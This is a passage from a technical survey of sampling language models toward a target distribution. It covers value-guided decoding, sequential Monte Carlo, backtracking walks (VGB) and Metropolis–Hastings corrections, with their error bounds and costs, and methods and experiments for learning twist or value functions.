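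## Whether backtracking and correction steps can repair poor estimates

Value-guided decoding keeps every token it draws. SMC can drop a bad prefix, but only by copying a better one from another particle. Value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB), a method from Rohatgi and colleagues, can instead delete tokens and try again. If the final score is exact and V̂ is positive for every prefix that could still succeed, VGB converges to the target distribution. Errors in V̂ then affect only how long convergence takes.

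### A walk that can go backwards

All the prefixes form a tree. The empty prefix is its root, each added token leads from a parent to a child, and the complete responses are its leaves. Value-guided decoding goes straight down from the root to a leaf, while VGB moves in both directions. At each step, it does the following:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current prefix.
2. Otherwise, give each child a weight equal to the base model's probability of the new token times V̂ of the extended prefix.
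3. Give the parent a weight equal to V̂ of the current prefix.
4. Move to one of these neighbours with probability proportional to its weight.

The root has no parent and a complete response has no children. For complete responses, the true score replaces V̂. After a fixed number of steps, the program outputs the response if it is complete and starts again otherwise. The pauses in step 1 are necessary because every move changes the length by one. Without them, the walk would always be at an even length after an even number of moves and would never settle into a fixed distribution.

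The odds that the walk adds a token rather than deleting one equal the average of V̂ one token later divided by V̂ at the current prefix. SMC with the locally optimal proposal weights particles by this same ratio. With exact values the ratio is 1, so the walk is equally likely to add or delete a token. If V̂ overestimates a prefix relative to its continuations, the walk is more likely to delete a token.

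In the perturbed three-token example, where V̂ is 50% too high after each a, the walk is still more likely to add an a than a b. But from the middle of a response, it deletes an a about 55% of the time and a b 44% of the time. In the example where V̂ lags one bit behind, V̂ gives no guidance on which bit to add. The walk then deletes a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time.

### Why complete responses follow the target

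These deletions give exactly the right distribution because VGB always chooses among links in proportion to fixed weights. We give the link between a prefix and its parent the weight π_ref(prefix)·V̂(prefix). Multiplying all of VGB's weights at a prefix by the base model's probability of that prefix then gives the weights of the links that meet there.

In the long run, a walk like this visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response y has only one link, with weight π_ref(y)·τ(y), which is proportional to π*(y). So the walk visits complete responses in exactly the target's proportions, whatever the intermediate values are.

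With exact values, the links into prefixes of each length have a total weight of Z. There are H lengths, and each link counts at both of its ends, so the total over all points is 2HZ. Complete responses account for Z of that total, so the walk spends a fraction 1/(2H) of its time at them.

VGB generalises Sinclair and Jerrum's 1989 random walk, which samples using approximate counts and corresponds to the special case of a uniform base model and a yes/no score. That walk can produce samples as accurate as required even when the counts are off by a polynomial factor.

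### How long the walk takes

Suppose V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of V* at every prefix and the program can look up the true score. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors in H, a walk of order

H² · (1 + ε_V)⁴ · log(1/δ)

steps ends at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε_V)H). Given that it does, the response is within δ of the target in total variation. The program has to repeat the walk about H times to get a complete response, so the total is of order H³.

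The proof follows Sinclair and Jerrum in looking for bottlenecks. To leave the subtree below a given prefix, the walk has to cross the link above that prefix. With exact values, each length below the prefix has at most as much total weight as this link, so the whole subtree has at most about 2H times as much. Errors in V̂ can increase this ratio by a factor of (1 + ε_V)². The walk settles in time at most of the order of the ratio squared, up to a logarithmic factor, which gives a bound of H²(1 + ε_V)⁴.

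For the perturbed example with an error of 50%, (1 + ε_V)⁴ is about 5 at every length. At H = 1,000, value-guided decoding has a total variation error above 0.99 on this example, while VGB can make its error arbitrarily small. But VGB takes on the order of a million steps per walk and a billion in all, compared with 1,000 for value-guided decoding. Making the walk spend more time at complete responses reduces the total to about H² steps, but Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that algorithms of this kind cannot improve on that.

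Unlike value-guided decoding and SMC, VGB also needs values that are scaled correctly from one length to the next. The checker that returns 1 for any prefix without a c is perfect guidance for value-guided decoding. In VGB, however, the children of such a prefix have a total weight of 2/3 and the parent has weight 1, so the walk moves forwards only 40% of the time. At H = 100, it takes about 5×10^18 moves on average to first complete a response. Multiplying the checker's output by (2/3)^(H−h) at length h gives the exact values and reduces the average to 10,000 moves.

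Rohatgi and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 32-token sentences that must not contain the letter "e". They multiplied a yes/no checker by α^(H−h) for various values of α. Changing α has no effect on value-guided decoding, but it changes how often VGB's walk backtracks. Over a broad range of α, VGB's sentences were more coherent than those from value-guided decoding, according to GPT-4o-mini, and had higher probability under a larger language model.

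### Estimates that are accurate only on average

Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse VGB when V̂/V* and V*/V̂ are at most 1 + ε_V only on average over prefixes from the target. This version doesn't require the true score either.

A severely undervalued prefix can now create a bottleneck that the walk almost never crosses, so the walk may not settle in polynomial time. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. The program runs for order H⁵(1 + ε_V)⁶/δ⁴ steps and outputs the prefix it had reached at a random time. Except for a set of responses with probability at most δ under the target, it then produces each response at least

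δ / (48·H·(1 + ε_V)²)

times as often as the target does. For H = 100, δ = 0.1 and averages of at most 2, this fraction is 1/192,000. That is a loose guarantee, but the fraction shrinks only polynomially with H.

This kind of guarantee, called coverage, is enough to find a good response. A program can draw a number of samples proportional to H/δ, up to a logarithmic factor, and use any yes/no test it can evaluate to pick the best one. Its success rate is then nearly as high as the target's. However, coverage doesn't ensure that the samples have the right distribution. Golowich and colleagues point out that, under the same average-case condition, their main SMC bound does guarantee closeness in total variation if C_act is bounded and the final score is exact.

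The estimates themselves can be repaired if V̂ is within ε_V·Z of V* at every prefix. Such a V̂ may still be zero at a prefix that could succeed, which would stop any of these samplers from reaching it. Rohatgi and colleagues show that adding ε_V·Z to all the estimates makes them meet the average-case condition with 2ε_V in place of ε_V. The new estimates are never too low, and they are too high by at most 2ε_V·Z. The repair requires a rough idea of Z, and when success is rare, an additive error as small as ε_V·Z is hard to achieve.

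### What VGB did in experiments

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first complete response instead of after a fixed number of steps, which they acknowledge can bias the output. In the perturbed example with an error of 50%, direct calculation gives a bias of only about 0.06 in total variation, even for very long responses. The walk has time to correct most of the response, leaving noticeable bias only in the last few tokens.

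The first test used the three-token a/b/c problem at lengths from 5 to 10, with small neural networks trained on 500 to 10,000 responses from the base model. VGB's output had a lower KL divergence from the target than value-guided decoding's, and this advantage grew with length. The number of steps VGB took grew roughly with the square of the length when the networks had plenty of training data, but faster when they had little.

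In the parity test, a response consists of eight to ten blocks of four or five bits. The last bit of each block is 1 if the block's earlier bits contain an odd number of 1s, and a response is correct only if every last bit is 0. The program therefore determines a block's result when it chooses the second-to-last bit, but the result is visible only in the last bit. Networks quickly learn to check the last bit but are slow to learn to compute the parity of the earlier ones.

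While a network is at this stage, value-guided decoding gets each block right about half the time. It restarts from the beginning after a mistake, so with ten blocks, about one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. VGB can instead delete the last few bits and continue. It found correct responses in less wall-clock time than value-guided decoding, and its advantage grew with the number of blocks. The theorems don't cover this test because V̂ is positive for some prefixes that cannot succeed, which makes V̂/V* infinite for those prefixes.

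In the balanced-brackets experiment, the base model was a small transformer trained on balanced strings of 32 brackets, 80% square and 20% round. The task was to complete a prefix of 16 round brackets, which is unusual for this model. The comparison methods drew up to 32 candidate blocks at a time and chose either the one with the highest value or one at random in proportion to value. After the first few rounds of training V̂, none of their settings matched VGB in both accuracy and the variety of correct completions, even though they could query the base model slightly more often.

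Another comparison looked at where opening brackets appeared on 12 other unusual prefixes, for which the base model succeeded 1% to 10% of the time. VGB's bracket positions were closer to the target than those of value-guided decoding after the early rounds of training, and VGB took fewer steps than whole-response rejection sampling.

In the last test, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Each method produced 1,000 correct test cases in each of 20 runs. The error in the distribution of their lengths averaged 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for value-guided decoding, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6. The difference is about twice its standard error. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they used, and 37% of the test cases were distinct for both.

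These results support the claim that backtracking reduces bias, but the responses are short. At the length of a typical mathematical solution, H² steps would take a long time, especially because each step depends on the previous one. The paper also implements a version of VGB with momentum, which tends to keep moving in the same direction and so reduces the back-and-forth. In the bracket task, the paper compares it only with methods that drew at most eight candidate blocks, because those used a similar number of queries.

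### Corrections to complete responses

The Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to correct samples from an imperfect proposal, can be applied to complete responses without any backtracking. The program keeps a current response and generates another by value-guided decoding. If w is the importance weight of a response relative to the guided output, the program switches to the new response with probability

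min(1, w(new) / w(current))

and otherwise keeps the old one. Responses that value-guided decoding produces too rarely have large weights, so the program keeps them for longer. Over many rounds, the current response approaches the target distribution.

Zhu and Lu prove that the error shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds when the one-step error ε of V̂ is of order 1/H. A standard bound for this kind of chain shows why the condition matters. If no response has a target probability more than W times its probability under the proposal, each round reduces the error by at least a factor of 1 − 1/W. One-step errors of at most ε give W ≤ (1 + ε)^(2H). For H = 100 and an error of at most 0.1, these are the numbers of rounds that are certain to suffice:

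| One-step error | Bound on W | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 1% | 7.3 | 16 |
| 10% | 1.9×10^8 | 4.4×10^8 |

The correction therefore works well for small errors that remain at the end, but it doesn't stop errors from compounding along the response. In the perturbed example with an error of 50%, the guided output is still 20.4 nats from the target at H = 1,000. The compute that Metropolis–Hastings needs then grows exponentially with H, as it does when reweighting complete responses.

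As mentioned earlier, Golowich and colleagues correct SMC by accepting or rejecting whole runs. Their outer rejection loop keeps a run's response with probability

min(1, (estimate of Z) / (2(1 + ε_V)·V̂(empty prefix)))

and otherwise starts a new run. The denominator is at least 2Z, so the rule is exact unless a run overestimates Z by more than a factor of two.

The proof shows that with enough particles, the estimate is within 50% of Z except with a very small probability. It suffices to have a number of particles of order

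H · (1 + ε_V)⁴ · C_act² · log((1 + ε_V)H/δ)

and at most about (1 + ε_V)²·log(1/δ) runs. For H = 1,000 and values within a factor of two, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies this number of particles by about 1.5. The main SMC bound would require 10,000 times as many. The price is that V̂ has to be within the stated factor of V* at every prefix, whereas the main bound requires only average accuracy.

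If the program can list all possible next steps, it can use the locally optimal proposal in each run. Golowich and colleagues show that the number of particles is then proportional to Hε_V², so very accurate values need far fewer particles.

### Comparing the costs

The table leaves out constants, logarithms of H, and factors that depend on C_act, the size of the error in V̂, or L, the most that one step can change V̂.

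| Method | Accuracy required of V̂ | Total work | Sequential rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMC | Bounded average error | H³/δ² | H |
| SMC with outer rejection | Constant factor at every prefix | H²·log²(1/δ) | H per run |
| VGB | Constant factor at every prefix | H³·log(1/δ) | H² per walk |
| Guided paths with Metropolis–Hastings | One-step error of order 1/H | H³·log(1/δ) | H per path |

VGB's total work falls to about H² if the walk spends much of its time at complete responses. SMC with outer rejection then does a similar amount of work but finishes much sooner on parallel hardware. At H = 1,000, SMC needs 1,000 rounds of generation per run, while a VGB walk needs about a million sequential rounds.

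The methods also require different information in advance. Plain SMC needs only N, although choosing N from the theorem requires bounds on C_act and the errors. The outer loop needs a bound on the global error of V̂. VGB needs correctly scaled values. When its steps are sentences rather than tokens, setting its acceptance probabilities also requires a limit on how much V̂ can rise in one step. Zhu and Lu present the Metropolis–Hastings method as avoiding this last requirement.

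Under the condition on the one-step error, plain SMC takes time of order L⁶H²/δ, while guided paths with Metropolis–Hastings take time of order L·H³·log(1/δ). Metropolis–Hastings is therefore faster when V̂ can change sharply in one step or when δ is very small.

Golowich and colleagues explain precisely why VGB and SMC tolerate similar errors. They define a particle method that gives each prefix a random number of extensions, with an average equal to the SMC weight. The prefixes it visits have the same distribution as those VGB visits over a matching stretch of its walk. VGB explores them one branch at a time, while the particle method explores all prefixes of the same length together.

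With exact values, each prefix in this particle method has one extension on average. Most lines therefore die out by chance, and the descendants of a single starting particle reach length H with probability 1/(H + 1). This probability corresponds to the small share of time VGB spends at complete responses. Ordinary SMC avoids extinction by resampling to a fixed population size.

### What a method without lookahead cannot do

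SMC selects which prefixes to keep at length h using only the values at lengths up to h. Golowich and colleagues call such methods myopic and prove that these methods sometimes need more particles as responses get longer, even when V̂ is off by at most a constant factor.

The theorem concerns problems with C_act = 2 in which V̂ is within a factor of e³, or about 20, of V* at every prefix. It shows that no myopic method with at most

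log H / (4·log log H)

particles works for all such problems once H is large. For any such method, there is a problem and a set of responses with at least half of the target's probability that the method produces with probability below H^(−1/5). The theorem allows the method unlimited computation and lets it look up V̂ for every prefix up to the current length, so the obstacle is the number of prefixes it can keep.

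The proof constructs a harder problem for each additional particle. For one particle, V̂ lags one bit behind, as in the earlier example, so the program has to guess every bit. For two particles, the response consists of blocks, and V̂ doesn't show whether the first bit of a block was a good choice until the block ends. Each block contains a copy of the one-particle problem between its first bit and its end.

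If both particles have the same first bit, that bit is a guess. If they have different first bits, each has to get through the middle of the block alone. Repeating the block many times makes failure likely in either case. The problem for three particles contains copies of the problem for two, and so on. The length multiplies with each added particle, which is why the number of particles in the theorem grows slowly with H.

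The bound is tiny at practical lengths and doesn't reach two particles until H is about 2×10^11. The theorem shows that no fixed number of particles is enough for every length, but not that SMC needs many particles for a proof of a few thousand tokens.

This bound is far below the number of particles known to suffice, which grows like H with the outer rejection loop and like H² in the main SMC bound. Golowich and colleagues leave open how many particles are needed and whether looking ahead could reduce the computation. VGB can use later values to undo earlier choices, so it is not myopic, but it takes at least about H² steps. Nobody has shown whether another method could succeed with fewer than order H² queries to the base model and V̂.

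### When V̂ is exponentially wrong

All these guarantees depend on the size of the error in V̂. In the earlier 200-step example, V̂ undervalues proofs by contradiction more and more until the halfway point, then recovers. SMC almost always loses these proofs.

VGB still has the right long-run distribution, in which half of the complete proofs use contradiction. But to reach a proof by contradiction, the walk has to cross links with as little as 1/13,800 of their proper weight. This takes about 1.2×10^8 moves on average, compared with 120,000 when the values are exact. With 400 steps instead of 200, it takes about 3×10^12 moves. Stopping at the first complete proof doesn't help, because that proof would use contradiction less than one time in a thousand.

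The outer loop and Metropolis–Hastings don't avoid the problem either. The outer loop's guarantee requires a number of particles that grows with the fourth power of the error, and Metropolis–Hastings can't sample the missing kind of response until value-guided decoding produces it. In the hidden-string problem, where V̂ may contain no information about the string until the end, backtracking only changes the search order.

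## What it costs to learn a twist or value function

In practice V̂ is usually a neural network trained on examples of how partial responses turn out, and the bounds for SMC and VGB leave out the work of training it. If the base model almost never succeeds, useful examples are as rare as the samples the developer wanted, and training may require exponentially many samples before guided sampling begins. Whether it does depends on where the first successful examples come from and how far the network generalises from them.

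### Regression on completed responses

*FUDGE* and *Controlled Decoding* both learn from rollouts, which are completions that the base model writes from a given prefix. *FUDGE* treats a yes/no score as a classification problem and minimises the average of

−τ(y)·log V̂(prefix) − (1 − τ(y))·log(1 − V̂(prefix))

One version of *Controlled Decoding* minimises the average of (V̂(prefix) − τ(y))² instead. Both averages are lowest when V̂ equals V*, because V* is the average score of the prefix's completions. A single response from the base model provides one training example per prefix, since the rest of the response is a rollout from that prefix.

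The difficulty is the number of rollouts. If completions from a prefix succeed with probability p, the success rate in n rollouts has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(np)). Getting this down to 10% takes about 100/p rollouts when p is small. These are the numbers for a prefix without a c in the three-token example:

| Tokens left | Success probability | Rollouts for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
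| 1 | 0.67 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 5,700 |
| 40 | 9×10^-8 | 1.1×10^9 |
| 100 | 2.5×10^-18 | 4×10^19 |

Accepting larger errors doesn't help much. An accuracy of 50% still takes about 4/p rollouts, and seeing even one success takes 1/p on average.

A network with the right structure for this problem doesn't have to estimate each prefix separately, though. Suppose it assigns zero to any prefix containing a c and α^k to any other prefix with k tokens remaining. It then has to learn only α, which it can do from prefixes with one token left. About 500,000 one-token rollouts are enough to estimate α to within 0.1%, which gives the value of the empty prefix at H = 100 to within about 10%. Estimating that value directly to the same accuracy would take 4×10^19 complete rollouts.

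The training prefixes matter as much as the structure. If the developer generates a million whole responses of 100 tokens from the base model, all of them will almost certainly contain a c. Every training example will score zero, so the regression will learn V̂ = 0 everywhere. The 500,000 short rollouts work only because they start from 99 good tokens, which the base model would almost never write. Existing solutions to similar problems could supply such prefixes, but a developer without those solutions must search for the prefixes.

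The two losses also differ in how strongly they penalise errors at small values. If V* is 0.001 and V̂ is half that, the squared error increases by 2.5×10^-7, while the classification loss increases by about 1.9×10^-4. In general, when V* is a small value p, an estimate of p/2 adds about p²/4 to the squared error and 0.19p to the classification loss. Both training signals weaken on hard problems, but the one from squared error weakens much faster. Zhu and Lu list three further sources of error in this kind of regression: the network may be unable to represent V*, the number of rollouts is finite, and the optimiser may stop short of the best fit.

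### Training on prefixes from the target

Another way to learn V* is to compare prefixes from the target with prefixes from the base model. SIXO, which Lawson and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a classifier to tell the two apart. With equal numbers of each, the best classifier's odds that a prefix came from the target are

π*(prefix) / π_ref(prefix) = V*(prefix) / Z

so the odds give V* up to a constant. Half of the training examples come from the target, which ensures that the network sees the prefixes that matter for sampling.

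The classifier's task becomes too easy when the two distributions are far apart. In the three-token example, a prefix of 50 tokens without a c is 6×10^8 times as likely under the target. If the classifier gives it odds of a million instead, the average loss rises by only about one part in a million. Training therefore does little to correct errors in large ratios, and two equally good prefixes can end up with very different values.

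Zhao and colleagues introduced contrastive twist learning (CTL), which compares the target with the distribution that the current V̂ implies. At each length, it minimises the KL divergence

KL( π* of prefixes ‖ intermediate target, π_ref·V̂ rescaled )

Each gradient update raises log V̂ on prefixes from the target and lowers it on prefixes from the current intermediate target. These changes cancel on average once the two distributions agree.

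This divergence is sensitive to the errors that do the most harm in SMC. In the earlier example, where V̂ is 10^12 times too high for one in 100,000 target prefixes, the mean squared error of log V̂ was only 0.008, but the CTL divergence is about 16 nats. If V̂ is instead 10^12 times too low for those prefixes, the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, and SMC loses almost nothing by dropping them. However, a small divergence doesn't bound χ²_h, which is about 10^7 in the second case. Training also has to sample an overvalued prefix before it can correct its value.

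CTL can estimate the second half of its gradient from weighted samples of the base model. The first half needs samples from the target. Zhao and colleagues describe several ways to get them:

- Rejection sampling gives exact samples, at the usual cost of whole-response sampling.
- SMC with the current V̂ gives approximate samples, which the program weights by the true score.
- For some tasks, the base model can generate the condition and a matching response together, so exact samples are free.

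The last option works for infilling, where the program has to write text that leads into a given ending. The base model writes 25 tokens, the program treats the last ten as the given ending, and the first 15 are an exact sample from the target for that ending, so training doesn't require searching for successful samples. But the endings are ones the base model tends to write, so the method provides few examples for an unusual ending, and it doesn't make it easier to find examples of a rare property fixed in advance.

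Training V̂ on SMC samples is more general but somewhat circular, because finding the training examples requires a good V̂. If the score is yes/no and no sampled response passes, all the weights are zero and training can't start. A graded score avoids this problem because some responses always score higher than others, even when none is good.

### Training on the next step

The exact value of a prefix equals the average exact value one step later. Soft Bellman losses, also called soft Q-learning losses, train V̂ to satisfy this equation. In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, the loss at each unfinished prefix is

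( log[average of V̂ one token later] − log V̂(prefix) )²

and a similar term at the end compares log V̂ with log τ. Training treats the average as fixed and adjusts only the value of the current prefix. Path-consistency losses apply the same idea over several steps at a time.

We can learn small values with such a loss without waiting for rare successes, such as a rollout with a probability like 10^-18. In the softer three-token rule, where each c multiplies the score by 0.1, the average score over the last token is 0.7 times the score so far. Once V̂ is right one token from the end, we can use it to train the values two tokens from the end, and so on back to the start.

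But information from the final score has to propagate back through every step. If V̂ starts out constant, every comparison except the last already balances, so at first the network learns only from the end of the response. The scored responses must also include good ones, or the network learns accurate values only for bad prefixes. One-step errors in the same direction compound, so an error of 1% per step becomes a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 steps.

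Zhu and Lu connect these losses to the two kinds of sampler guarantee. Soft Bellman losses target the one-step error in their own theorem, while rollout regression fits more naturally with global error. They suggest regression could also target the one-step error through "double sampling", which uses two independent continuations of the same prefix so that sampling noise doesn't bias the squared difference.

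| Objective | Error it controls | Source of the first successes |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout regression | Global, averaged over training prefixes | Completions by the base model |
| SIXO | Global, as a ratio of target to base | Samples from the target |
| CTL | Global, as a KL divergence from the target | Exact or reweighted target samples |
| Soft Bellman | One-step | Final scores, passed backwards |

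### Testing whether the sampler worked

Effective sample size isn't a reliable test of whether a trained V̂ is good enough. Zhao and colleagues give a stronger test, based on upper and lower bounds on log Z.

The lower bound comes from an ordinary SMC run. Its estimate of Z is correct on average, and because the logarithm is concave, the average of the log estimate is at most log Z. The upper bound comes from a run that includes an exact sample from the target among the particles and always keeps that sample's next prefix when resampling. The other particles are resampled as usual. Zhao and colleagues prove that the average log estimate from these runs is at least log Z.

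The gap between the bounds limits the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the SMC output and the target. By a standard inequality, a gap of G nats means a total variation distance of at most (√G)/2. For example, a gap of 0.04 nats guarantees a distance of at most 0.1.

Planting a target sample among the particles exposes omissions that ordinary runs can't reveal. In the three-token problem at H = 100, an ordinary run with 1,000 particles, a constant twist and no resampling almost certainly estimates Z as zero. If one of the particles is a planted response, only that response passes, so the estimate is 1/1,000. Its logarithm is −6.9, while the true log Z is −40.5. The large gap between the two runs' estimates shows that sampling has failed.

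The upper bound is an average over target samples, so a single planted sample may not reveal that SMC misses other kinds of response. The test also requires at least one exact sample. Infilling problems come with exact samples, but for problems that don't, the test is largely limited to targets that whole-response sampling can still reach.

### Early experiments with learned twists

Zhao and colleagues applied the test to stories from a small model called TinyStories. The target contained only stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of roughly 12 to 14 nats. The researchers trained V̂ with CTL on approximate target samples.

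Whole-response importance sampling from the base model generally found no story that met the threshold. SMC with the base model as proposal eventually reached tight bounds, but needed many particles. With the locally optimal proposal, the bounds became tight with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no noticeable difference. Here the learned V̂ was accurate enough that its errors did not build up much over a short story.

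A second set of experiments compared training methods by how far a single guided response was from the target, without resampling. One task used a graded toxicity score, another asked GPT-2 Medium for one-star product reviews, and the third was the infilling task with 15 tokens to write. Two of the methods train a sampler directly instead of learning V̂. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) makes target samples more likely, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The table gives the KL divergence of the target from each sampler in nats:

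| Method | Toxic stories | Reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Soft Bellman | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| *FUDGE* | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

CTL did best on the first two tasks, where training used approximate target samples. In infilling, where exact samples were readily available, DPG did best and SIXO came second. *FUDGE*, which learns only from base-model rollouts, did worst on the first and third tasks. The infilling results are averages over 2,000 endings, and one network had to learn the values for all of them. Even the best method was still about a third of a nat per token from the target. If the error per token stayed the same, a 150-token response would be 49 nats from the target.

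The experiments show that training can find useful guidance for moderately rare targets. The responses were too short to show how training scales with H, and the divergences don't include the compute used for training.

### Learning values for mathematics

Feng, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained one value function for a whole collection of problems. The base models were Llemma-7B and DeepSeek-7B, fine-tuned on worked solutions. For each training problem, they sampled 40 or 80 solutions, depending on the base model, and checked the final answers with a program. CTL then used the correct solutions as samples from the target, so no human had to label individual steps.

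Feng and colleagues dropped every training problem on which the solutions were all correct or all wrong. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 55% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 80 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 8%. The hardest problems therefore rarely contribute training data, and the network has to generalise to them from easier ones.

At test time, the program resampled groups of 40 partial solutions at most five times and never in the first 50 tokens. It used the square root of the learned value as the twist, so a partial solution with four times the value of another got only twice as many copies. Feng and colleagues show that this choice minimises the variance of the next weight when the proposal is the base model and the later twists are fixed. In a test with Llemma-7B, using the square root solved more problems than using the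 value itself.

Each method generated 240 solutions per problem and chose an answer by voting. The comparison labelled "final check" weights each vote by a verifier that Feng and colleagues trained on the same solutions but applied only to finished ones. These are the percentages solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Method | Llemma-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 41.2 | 52.8 |
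| Voting with a final check | 43.0 | 55.0 |
| Twisted SMC, plain voting | 44.2 | 55.6 |
| Twisted SMC, weighted voting | 46.4 | 60.8 |

Resampling alone raised the share of problems solved by about three points, and weighting the votes raised it further. With 500 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about two points. On a second set of 500 problems, twisted SMC with weighted voting again beat the best alternative, by four points for Llemma-7B and three for DeepSeek-7B.

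Plain voting already solved about half the problems, so we can learn little from the results about targets that whole-response sampling can't reach. But they show that one round of training can serve many new prompts. A value function trained on another model's solutions guided Llemma-7B less well than one trained on Llemma-7B's own solutions, as the definition of V* would suggest.

### Moving towards the target in stages

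When rewards are too sparse for one round of training, a developer can move the base model part of the way toward the target and train again. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) does this with the TinyStories model. The score is a classifier's toxicity probability raised to a power. Rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of stories when the power was 1 and 0.06% when it was 10.

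Their procedure for the harder target has four steps:

1. Train V̂ with CTL for the original base model.
2. Generate stories by SMC with this V̂.
3. Fine-tune the base model on those stories.
4. Train a new V̂ for the fine-tuned model, then repeat from step 2.

To keep the final target the same, the program multiplies the original score by the ratio of the original model's probability to the new model's probability. The new V̂ then has to cover only the remaining difference. Each change to the base model also changes V*, so the program can't keep the old values unchanged. *TPPO* (2026) describes a similar problem in its reinforcement learning method for language models, where the target of the value regression changes whenever training updates the model.

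Over two rounds of fine-tuning, the average toxicity of the SMC samples moved closer to the target's, even with few particles. The KL divergence of the target from a single guided response fell from 7.971 nats to 7.030 after the first round, but only to 7.016 after the second.

Because the score is never above 1, the paper's rejection-sampling acceptance rate of 0.06% puts the base model at most about 7.5 nats from the target. The average toxicity of 0.913 under the target lowers this limit to about 6.6. If the measurements used stories of the same length, the guided sampler was still further from the target than the base model by this measure. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on a limited set of stories made other toxic stories less likely. SMC can still produce very toxic samples from such a model, but they may lack the target's variety.

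Kim and colleagues used the final target from the first round, so that round still started with the full gap. A developer could instead raise the power gradually from 0 to 10 and train a sampler for each intermediate target.

Gradual stages greatly reduce the number of responses needed in the three-token problem. Each stage multiplies the score by a weight for every c, and the weight falls from 1 to 0 over the stages. At H = 100, nine stages are enough to keep each one within about one nat of the one before, although the final target is 40.5 nats from the base model. If each stage reweights 1,000 whole responses from the previous stage's sampler, the effective sample size stays above about 150, which is enough to estimate the new frequency of c and build the next sampler. This takes about 9,000 responses in total, compared with 4×10^17 for one success without stages. The number of stages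 grows roughly like √H.

This works because the score has useful intermediate versions and the sampler has only one frequency to learn. In the three-token problem, the intermediate scores depend on how many c's there are, not only on whether there are any. Raising τ to a power doesn't change a yes/no score, since 0 and 1 stay the same. With a hidden string, partial matches get no credit, so there is no intermediate target.

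Small steps are not always enough either. Suppose a rare kind of response has probability 2^-100 under the base model but a score 2^100 times as high as the rest, so it makes up half of the target. Raising the score gradually over 100 stages doubles the odds of the rare kind at each stage, and each stage is within 0.06 nats of the one before. But at stage 80 the rare kind still has a probability of about one in a million, so 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain none. Training only on such samples gives the sampler no signal to make the rare kind more common, so at the last stage it still misses half of the target.

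Stages keep the computation low if each sampler matches its target closely enough to carry every important kind of response into the next stage. The divergence between the planned targets can't show whether the samplers do this.

### Spreading the cost of training

Suppose training uses as much compute as generating A whole responses, and each guided sample then uses as much as generating g responses. If whole-response sampling takes w responses per success, training reduces total compute after about A/(w − g) samples.

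With A = 10 million and g = 10, the break-even point is about 10,000 samples when the base model succeeds once in a thousand tries, and about ten when it succeeds once in a million. But if the training data consist only of ordinary base-model responses, ten million of them contain about ten successes in the second case. The developer would have to learn V̂ from ten good examples and would already have ten exact samples. In general, the break-even point is close to the number of successes found during training, so guidance learned this way saves compute only for someone who wants more exact samples than the training set already contains.

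A value function shared across prompts can be trained on successes from easy prompts and then used to guide sampling on harder ones, as in the mathematics experiments. This avoids the need for exponentially many samples on the hard prompts only if the values generalise to them. If a prompt needs its own hidden information, training on it can't avoid the search for that information, as the worst-case arguments show.

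The size of the network matters too, because the program evaluates V̂ at every step. Kim and colleagues used a small multilayer perceptron for this reason and note that a larger network could represent better twists but would slow sampling. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a value model with 82 million parameters guides a language model with 8 billion, which also works in steps but fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. A value model about one-hundredth the size of the base model adds little computation to each evaluation.

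Checking the values takes more rollouts. To save compute, the *TPPO* experiments, with models of up to nine billion parameters, estimated the true values only at selected points and for a subset of prompts. Those estimates were noisy and could miss changes between the selected points. When successes are rare, accurately checking the value of even one early prefix takes the same 100/p rollouts as learning it directly.

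### What a training guarantee would have to cover

Ordinary learning theory can bound the average error of V̂ on new data from the training distribution. If that distribution is the base model, we still need a bound for prefixes from the target. The average of any non-negative error under the target is at most its average under the base model times the largest ratio of target to base probability. For prefixes of length h in the three-token example, this ratio is (3/2)^h, or about 6×10^8 at 50 tokens. A guarantee that relies on this inequality alone therefore needs an average error under the base model that is exponentially small in h.

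Sampling the training prefixes from the target removes the conversion factor but requires target samples, which V̂ was meant to help produce. Training in stages can avoid both problems when each stage's sampler covers the next stage's target, but a proof must also bound the errors carried from one stage to the next. No theorem yet guarantees that CTL, soft Bellman training or staged fine-tuning learns an adequate V̂ for a realistic language model from polynomially many samples.

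A program that already has a fairly good V̂ can make some progress if it can learn more about V* while sampling. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, study this case as a model of test-time training, in which a developer updates a language model's weights while the model works on a problem. They first prove that when V̂ is only within a constant factor of V* at every prefix, any sampler needs about H² queries in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, so none can improve much on VGB's or SMC's dependence on length without further information.

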